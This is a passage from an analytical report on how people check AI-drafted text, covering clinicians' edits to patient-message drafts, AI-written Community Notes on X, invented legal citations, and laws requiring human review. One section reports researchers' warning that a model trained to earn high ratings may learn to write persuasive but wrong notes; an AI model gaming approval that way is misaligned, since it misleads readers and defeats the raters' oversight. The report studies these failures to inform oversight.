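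The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the elements of a good reply, scored 0.26. One clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another clinician, scored 0.24. The score counts differences from one particular clinician's reply as edits, but competent clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so a low score doesn't mean that the draft is wrong.

Clinicians also keep draft text that they wouldn't have written themselves. In the study by Chen and colleagues, oncologists kept most of the text in 169-word drafts, although their own replies were about 34 words long. The Dartmouth score therefore probably overstates how much real clinicians edit, and it may also overstate how much of their own judgment ends up in the reply.

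Some of the differences point to real weaknesses in the drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but three small open models without special training or prompting did so in only 2% of their drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft was about adjusting to the medication, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

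Tim Burdick, a physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, says that editing 75% of a drafted message may take longer than writing the message from scratch. He guesses that drafts become substantially useful when physicians edit less than 30% of the content, and says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The study leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

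The Groningen logs are a closer test of the claim. Clinicians who started from a draft but discarded nearly all of it took a median of 171 seconds in total, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page. A bad draft may slow clinicians down, but the researchers considered total times similar across the groups, and the discarded drafts may have been for harder messages.

### Why clinicians leave drafts unused

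Clinicians may often leave drafts unused because they have a better option, rather than because they distrust AI. Someone who only needs to confirm that a refill is on its way can type that faster than they can shorten a draft written as a polite letter. Drafts can also be unsuitable for the patient's question. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of drafts in primary care, found that 40% of replies to general messages and 53% of replies to clerical ones had weaknesses in the information they gave. The system that wrote them had access to patients' medications but not to the notes from their visits.

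Personal preference also affects whether clinicians use a draft. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated replies, and their agreement on which were usable was 0.012, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. If physicians disagree that much about the same text, the fact that a draft went unused is weak evidence about its quality. In Groningen, neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft and oncologists 21%, even though every specialty used the same prompts.

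Usage logs don't show whether clinicians rejected drafts out of good judgment or distrust. For example, clinicians at two clinics could each use 20 of 100 drafts. In the first clinic, only 20 drafts are good, and the clinicians use exactly those. In the second, 80 are good, but the clinicians use only 15 of them, plus 5 with errors they miss. Both logs show 20% use, although the second clinic has both under-reliance and a safety problem. Edit rates are just as ambiguous. Wang and Wang point out that a low rate can mean that the drafts are good, that the review is superficial, or that clinicians trust the machine too much.

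Hospitals could tell these clinics apart by having reviewers check a sample of drafts, and the messages clinicians sent, against the patients' charts. This would give the catch rate, the repair rate and the harmful edit rate for real messages. Software could do some of the checking, such as the system described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which retrieves local context and uses language models to identify errors in drafts. But hospitals would still need several human reviewers for each message, because clinicians often disagree about what is correct. In the Mayo study, their agreement was 0.61 for empathy and only 0.25 for correctness.

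## Deployed systems: AI-drafted fact-checks on X

The social media platform X runs Community Notes, a program that places short corrections with sources under misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. AI accounts have also written notes since September 2025, and a year later they were writing more than half of the notes X showed users. Dozens of people often rate a single AI draft. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outside researchers can study the program more closely than a hospital's inbox, although the data don't record which notes are true.

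### How a note gets shown

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows the note under the post if its score is high enough, but the score isn't a simple average. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal for adding AI writers that X employees helped to write, give the core of the scoring rule:

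predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous this rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. The product of f_u and f_n raises the predicted rating when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. Software fits all these numbers to the ratings. It isn't given raters' politics, but the viewpoints it infers from who agrees with whom closely follow political ideology.

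For example, suppose 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = 1) judge two notes. All the raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.3.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Slant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |

Note A would win a majority vote, but note B gets the higher score because people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The rule attributes much of note A's support to its slant.

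The rule also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. In a simplified version, a note whose ratings are on average d above what the rule would otherwise predict gets this score from n ratings:

score = n·d / (n + λ)

If d is 0.4 and λ, the strength of the pull, is 10, the score is 0.13 after 5 ratings and 0.33 after 50. A good note therefore stays hidden, with the status "Needs More Ratings", if few people rate it.

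### AI accounts that submit notes

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X (2026), describes how the platform admits AI writers. A new account first submits 50 test notes. At least 95% of these must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. Another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this test, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

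An account's daily quota then depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

The count leaves out recent notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. An account with a hit rate of 10% can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit up to 500. AI accounts can only write about posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Raters can see that an AI wrote the note.

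The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which runs several accounts. Two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. In four weeks of June 2026, the system drafted about 240,000 notes. Software rejected about five-sixths of them before any volunteer saw them. The system submitted the remaining 40,000 or so, of which about 3,600 were shown. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

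### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast looked for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The researchers compared the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

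X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. This comparison favors the human notes, because volunteers can write as soon as they see a post, while AI accounts have to wait for users to flag it. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, which lowers the AI notes' scores under the rule.

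Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings instead of final scores, using a statistical model that accounts for differences between notes and between raters. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. The researchers describe the AI notes' advantage as holding across the political spectrum, but the difference in its size matters because a note needs support from both sides.

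The second correction recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. With so few ratings per note, only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have been shown, and that difference could be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%.

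Raters found the notes from this one AI writer about as good as the volunteers' notes, or slightly better. They praised the AI notes more often for their sources and criticized them less often for bias. But raters who were not fully satisfied were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for volunteers' notes). The system often mistook jokes, satire or opinions for factual claims.

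### Why X shows AI notes more often

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank analysis from June 2026, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Shown, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
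| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

The R Street Institute concludes that the AI notes are better, but it compares notes on different posts. Volunteers can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone sees, while AI accounts choose from posts that users have already flagged. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X showed 18.0% of the human notes, which is twice the human average and the same as R Street's figure for AI. The choice of posts could therefore explain most of the gap between how often X shows AI notes and how often it shows human ones.

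R Street also estimates that X would have shown another 6,193 AI notes if people had fully rated the 7,040 that had too few ratings. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that received a verdict. They may well be worse, since raters might skip notes that seem pointless.

R Street found the same weakness that Li and Bakker did. Half of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

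### Drafts that contributors help to revise

The other hybrid form, the Collaborative Note, began on February 5, 2026. A contributor's request for a note now also prompts an AI to draft one, which contributors can rate or suggest changes to, according to *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget).

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every Collaborative Note up to May 5, 2026, with 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Only people with a record of writing helpful notes can request one. Grok reads the post, the comments and any existing notes, and writes a draft. Once the draft has five ratings, the system can score it. The model readily replaces a draft that raters reject, but changes one they approve only for a strong reason. The note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

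This resembles Find-Fix-Verify, which split editing between different workers, except that a model does the fixing. The model also decides which suggestions to accept. It adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a personal or moral judgment. It adopted 4% of suggestions that objected to AI notes altogether, such as "Stop doing AI notes".

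Many of the suggestions gave the model little useful information. About 40% disputed a claim, for example by pointing out that a video was from 2024, not 2026, but 21% were mainly about whether the post needed a note at all. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

On average, the final version of a note scored higher than its first draft, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues take this as evidence that human feedback improved the notes. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the system is most likely to rewrite low-scoring drafts, and a draft that scored badly by chance would probably score higher the next time even if unchanged. The raters also changed, since only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. A better test would have new raters score some unrevised drafts for comparison.

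There is some evidence that the content of the feedback mattered. In an analysis of 285 revisions, adjusted for the earlier score, scores rose more when the model had adopted a suggestion that disputed a claim and less when a suggestion came from someone with extreme political views.

Even so, X showed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI accounts and 9.0% of notes by people over the same period. The main reason may be that they got too few ratings. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, while Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for being shown at ten ratings. At least half of these notes had almost no chance of being shown, however good they were. Collaborative Notes might still be useful on posts where nobody else writes a note, since 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note.

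### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and people on both sides could find a false note helpful. The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. That study was done in 2024, before AI accounts wrote notes, and its subject has many authoritative sources.

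In their proposal, Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn high scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Training a model on people's approval of its answers carries the same danger. They suggested helping raters by having one AI attack a note and another defend it.

X has since trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful, and another model to predict which notes raters will approve. The Community Writer has one check on its evidence, which compares screenshots of the cited pages with the images or video in the post. But Miller and colleagues judge the system by how many notes X shows, how many people see them, how quickly they appear and how many ratings they use, none of which would reveal whether a convincing note is false.

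A wrong note can also spread without raters' approval, because contributors see notes before the public does. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a case in which a screenshot of a wrong note about a protest video spread before enough people had rated the note. The note led to public accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC.

The opposite failure, in which a true note never appears, may be more common on political subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed the claims. Both people and AI accounts submitted notes, but none passed. DiResta, who runs an AI that writes notes on election rumors, found that an accurate and neutral note may still fail on an intensely partisan subject.

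### More notes, but not more raters

Most notes never get a verdict. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), written with the news site Indicator, reports that 88% of notes still need more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. *Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts that have at least one proposed. AI can write more notes, but people still have to rate them. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), the program had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but the numbers of active contributors and ratings had been roughly flat for two years.

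Li and colleagues expected AI notes to strain this limited supply of ratings. They suggested that AI accounts concentrate on posts where a note matters most, and that X reuse approved notes when the same claim comes up again. The Community Writer follows the first suggestion by skipping posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note. Skipping these posts and withdrawing some notes early seems to save raters a lot of work. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but received only 22% of the ratings. Withdrawing a note early may lose a good correction, but that is safer than publishing a false one.

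Speed also matters, because notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The benefit so far looks modest, since the Community Writer wrote 52% of the notes shown and those notes received 55% of the views.

### X's own accounts write most of the notes

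The share of AI-drafted notes among those shown has grown quickly. The table combines two Indicator analyses with the figures from Miller and colleagues and from DiResta.

| Period | Share of notes shown | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11% | All AI accounts |
| Early January 2026 | 18% | All AI accounts |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% | Eight AI accounts |
| June 2026 | 52% | X's Community Writer |
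| September 2026 | 55% | Six Community Writer accounts |

In May, Indicator described the people behind the leading accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In the autumn, X's engineers revealed that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. DiResta objects that Community Notes was supposed to shift decisions about misinformation from the company to users, and that X has now regained much of that power.

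X responds that its accounts can't publish notes without raters' approval. Miller and colleagues add that the code is public, that users' requests determine which posts go to the AI accounts, and that the Community Writer follows the same rules as outside writers. But its costs differ from those of an outside developer, who has to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X and would struggle to afford 240,000 drafts a month. About 9% of the notes from X's accounts are rated helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI accounts and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific volunteers. X's accounts therefore seem to owe their dominance more to volume than to better notes.

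Raters can reject a bad note from these accounts, but human writers are still needed to cover subjects that the accounts neglect. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI note. Miller and colleagues say that volunteers often do well on topics that change quickly or require nuanced awareness.

The early data gave little sign of the problem Li and colleagues worried about, that volunteers would lose interest once AI wrote most of the notes. R Street found that people wrote a stable 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026. Indicator reports that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% during 2025, but AI accounts still wrote few notes then.

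More recent figures suggest that X now shows fewer notes written by people. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes shown rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the new total, people wrote at most 45% of it, or about 84 notes for every 100 they wrote before. That is a fall of at least 16%, although Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Some volunteers may have given up, while others may have found that an AI note had already made their point.

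## Case reports: published errors and the duty to check

X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can count what volunteers approve and reject. Most organizations publish only the finished text, and a missed error becomes known when an opponent, a judge or a reader happens to find it. These cases can show in detail how a check failed, but not how often checks fail, because the public doesn't hear about errors caught before publication, such as an invented citation that a lawyer noticed and deleted.

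### Invented cases in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit over a knee injury on a flight. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the passenger, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it made up several court decisions. Schwartz checked one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up the decisions. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find them. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned Schwartz and LoDuca, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

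Either lawyer could have caught the invented cases by searching a legal database. Instead, one asked the AI that had invented them whether they were real, and the other relied on his colleague.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a judge also missed invented cases. Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, and the court refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had prepared the order and that the trial judge signed it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that judges in many state courts rely on lawyers to prepare such orders. The judge was therefore checking a draft, and probably assumed that the lawyer had already verified it.

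Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court threw out the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. According to an online list of such cases, 11 of the 15 citations in Lynch's briefs were invented, and her penalty was $2,500, the most the court's rules allowed.

Georgia courts have made the same mistake at least twice more. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a June 2026 appeal over another order that a lawyer had drafted. The appeals court called the practice "regrettable". In the second case, the order denied a new trial to the defendant in a murder case, and the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, admitted using AI to draft it, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The state supreme court had listed nine faulty citations,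 and Leslie then found 12 more in her own filings.

People who notice an error don't always fix it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law. That edit probably made the error harder for the next reader to catch, because readers can't check a paraphrase by searching for its exact words, as they can with a quotation.

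Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports another case, in which lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted citing nonexistent authorities across eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the AI platform mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked citations internally.

### Why the count isn't an error rate

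Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions that involve AI-invented material. The list had 87 cases in May 2025 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Charlotin's quarterly count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He logged 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which is plausible, but he finds cases through referrals and searches, so the counts for the most recent quarters may still grow. He also thinks people overrate the problem, telling Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

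Charlotin notes that his list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. Many trial rulings never reach a searchable database, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, and errors that nobody noticed can't appear on the list. Most known cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, so many of the filings had no professional checker.

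Other lists give different totals because they count different things. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 British cases by October 2026, including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes a search of published judgments that found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year, including undisclosed use of AI as well as invented law.

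Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer who wrote the brief denied using generative AI to write the section containing them, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that an AI incident tracker had listed the case anyway, though the tracker accurately reported the lawyer's denial.

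Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate of invalid citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of their article, *A Typology of Typos*, whose first explanation is that people are bad at citation too. If human mistakes already produce many invalid citations, a few thousand invented ones would hardly show among millions of filings. The result is compatible with a serious problem in some courts, but not with so many invented cases that they far outnumber ordinary typing errors.

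*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted by the conferences NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. These papers had all passed peer review. Calculating how often reviewers catch invented references would also require a count of the ones they caught.

### A refund and a false quotation

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that helps impose penalties on welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book that didn't exist. The report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment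 of its roughly A$440,000 fee. A corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

Rudge had an advantage over whoever approved the report, because he knew the professor's field and the title looked wrong to him. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to look up every reference, which is tedious but not difficult. A client paying for expert advice could reasonably expect that check.

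Newsrooms have published similar errors. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that The New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The summary may have been fair, but an editor who asked only whether it sounded like Poilievre would have missed the error. Catching it required comparing the words with a recording or transcript.

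Sometimes people discover an error without checking the text. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under an invented author's name. Its staff became suspicious when the supposed author sent an invoice with a different name on it.

### Checking a story you wrote yourself

Trattner (2026) describes a more promising arrangement in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

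At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, AI may not write the reporters' own stories, but it writes a short version of each finished one. The paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, gave these estimates:

| Task | Time per story |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

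Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. At 15 to 20 stories a day, that is about two fixes daily. He says invented facts are "almost never" a problem, and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way.

The reporter has just written the full story, so they know what the summary should contain and can notice an omission without research. A judge reviewing a proposed order or a physician reading a message from an unfamiliar patient can't easily do that. The narrow task probably helps too, because a model is less likely to invent things when it summarizes one supplied text. Trattner says he can't separate these two explanations.

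Nobody timed the work or planted errors in it, so the paper's good record may partly reflect undetected errors. Trattner also discloses that the owner of both newspapers helps fund his research center. But the time estimates are believable for a text this short, and they show that human checking can be worth the effort with little special equipment.

### Letting software check the proof

Mathematicians can hand over much more of the checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

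None of those three came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Lean would therefore reject a proof if a wrong sign broke the argument, however well the surrounding text read.

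Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most research. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), formal proofs reduce the need for repeated manual checking, which helps because no researcher can personally verify every result they use.

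People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could get Lean to accept a proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

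For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the full result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could believe that it did.

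Checking the statement alone can be a large job. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the statement false.

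Someone also has to run the code. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability. Still, Xena reports no reason to expect the remaining tests on OpenAI's papers to fail.

Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't turn a correct proof into a wrong one. It also leaves people with only the statement and its definitions to check. Lawyers and physicians can't get the same help with a whole answer, because nobody can formally specify what, for example, a good reply to a patient must contain.

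### Authors who have to explain the paper

A proof can be correct even if none of its authors understands it. Partly for this reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has new rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organizers write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and they worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions.

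STOC now requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the result and the ideas behind the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. It also requires all listed authors to be human and responsible for the submission, and to disclose substantial use of AI.

The video tests whether an author understands the paper, not whether the paper is right. An author who understands a proof well can still overlook a wrong sign in it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a correct proof could be rejected because its author speaks badly. The rule makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear and discuss results, but it would be a poor substitute for checking the mathematics.

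Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and they could hardly watch them all. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for nearly 700 hours. Divided among the committee's 99 members, that would be about seven hours each, on top of the time spent reading proofs.

### What the law requires

Courts have punished invented citations under existing rules. Under Rule 11 in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The Nebraska court said that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It struck the fictitious citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Other penalties have been modest. One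 lawyer in a Georgia federal court, who said he had filed an AI-written document by mistake, paid a $1,000 fine and almost $6,500 of the other side's costs, and had to take a course on AI.

Newer laws treat human review either as a duty or as a reason to drop another duty.

| Rule | What it covers | Role of human review | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | August 2026 in the original Act |
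| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | No AI label needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility | August 2026 |
| California's AB 3030 | AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information | No AI disclaimer needed if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message | January 2025 |

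In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who relies on Article 14 should check the current timetable for their kind of system.

Article 14 is unusually explicit about the checker's weaknesses. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since warnings and training did not prevent automation bias in earlier experiments.

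Neither of the two exemptions from labelling sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum review time. If the 20 physicians in the patient-message experiment had been answering real patients in California, their replies could have gone out without the disclaimer, including the drafts whose errors two-thirds of them missed. The disclaimer might not have changed how much patients trusted the replies, but it would have told them how to reach a person.

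### Can a law require an ability?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look safe enough to use, and can let the agency that bought it blame the employee who approved its output. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and that the public then review the plan.

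Green was writing about government decisions rather than drafted text, but the experiments on AI drafts mostly support his doubts about ability. Naito adds a simpler problem, which is that the checkers may not have enough time. Review can be thorough only if:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items, L the time needed to review each one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. A court that receives 1,000 filings a month, each needing half an hour, needs 500 hours of review time. If it has only 400, staff must skip or skim some filings. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once offsets only about 2.6 years of that growth.

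Naito hasn't calibrated the model with real data, and applies it to places where anyone can submit work, such as courts and patent offices. Some evidence supports the basic idea, though. When promotions leave patent examiners less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Defenders of review rules can reply that a rule may be useful even if the average checker is poor, because it settles who is responsible. A lawyer who must answer for every citation has a reason to look each one up and can't blame a chatbot. This is a good argument for court filings, because anyone with access to a database can find out within minutes whether a case exists, without needing a talent for spotting fakes by eye.

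The argument for a duty to check is weaker when effort doesn't reliably reveal the error. A physician can read a drafted reply carefully and still not think of a question it should have included. Offering double pay for accuracy didn't stop raters in the Gemini experiment from following the model's wrong verdicts. Naito borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they have little control over.

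Responsibility could instead fall partly on the organization that sets the workload and chooses the tool. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch faulty drafts could be required to show that they catch enough of them in the time they have, for example by planting errors in a test inbox. That would meet much of Green's objection while still leaving someone answerable for each message.

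## Surveys and labelling studies: who trusts a checked answer

Laws that waive the AI label after human review rest on the assumption that a reviewed text deserves more trust than an unreviewed one. The checker's trust in the draft affects how hard they look for errors, and the recipient's trust in the finished answer affects whether they act on it. These two kinds of trust can differ widely. Most physicians in the patient-message experiment called drafts trustworthy after missing errors in them, while patients may distrust a good reply once they learn that AI helped to write it.

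### How often people say they check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. The researchers also asked people to say in their own words whether they check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

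These answers are vague. More than a quarter of people just said yes, which could mean that they check every answer or one in ten. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Both figures can be right, because someone who checks most answers may still have relied on a few without checking them. Neither survey measured the share of answers that people check or the share of errors they catch.

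A quarter of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said they compare AI results with other sources, often with a search engine, and a few ask a second AI tool. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may skip the check when an error is hard to spot. An outdated height for the Eiffel Tower, for example, looks as plausible as the current one.

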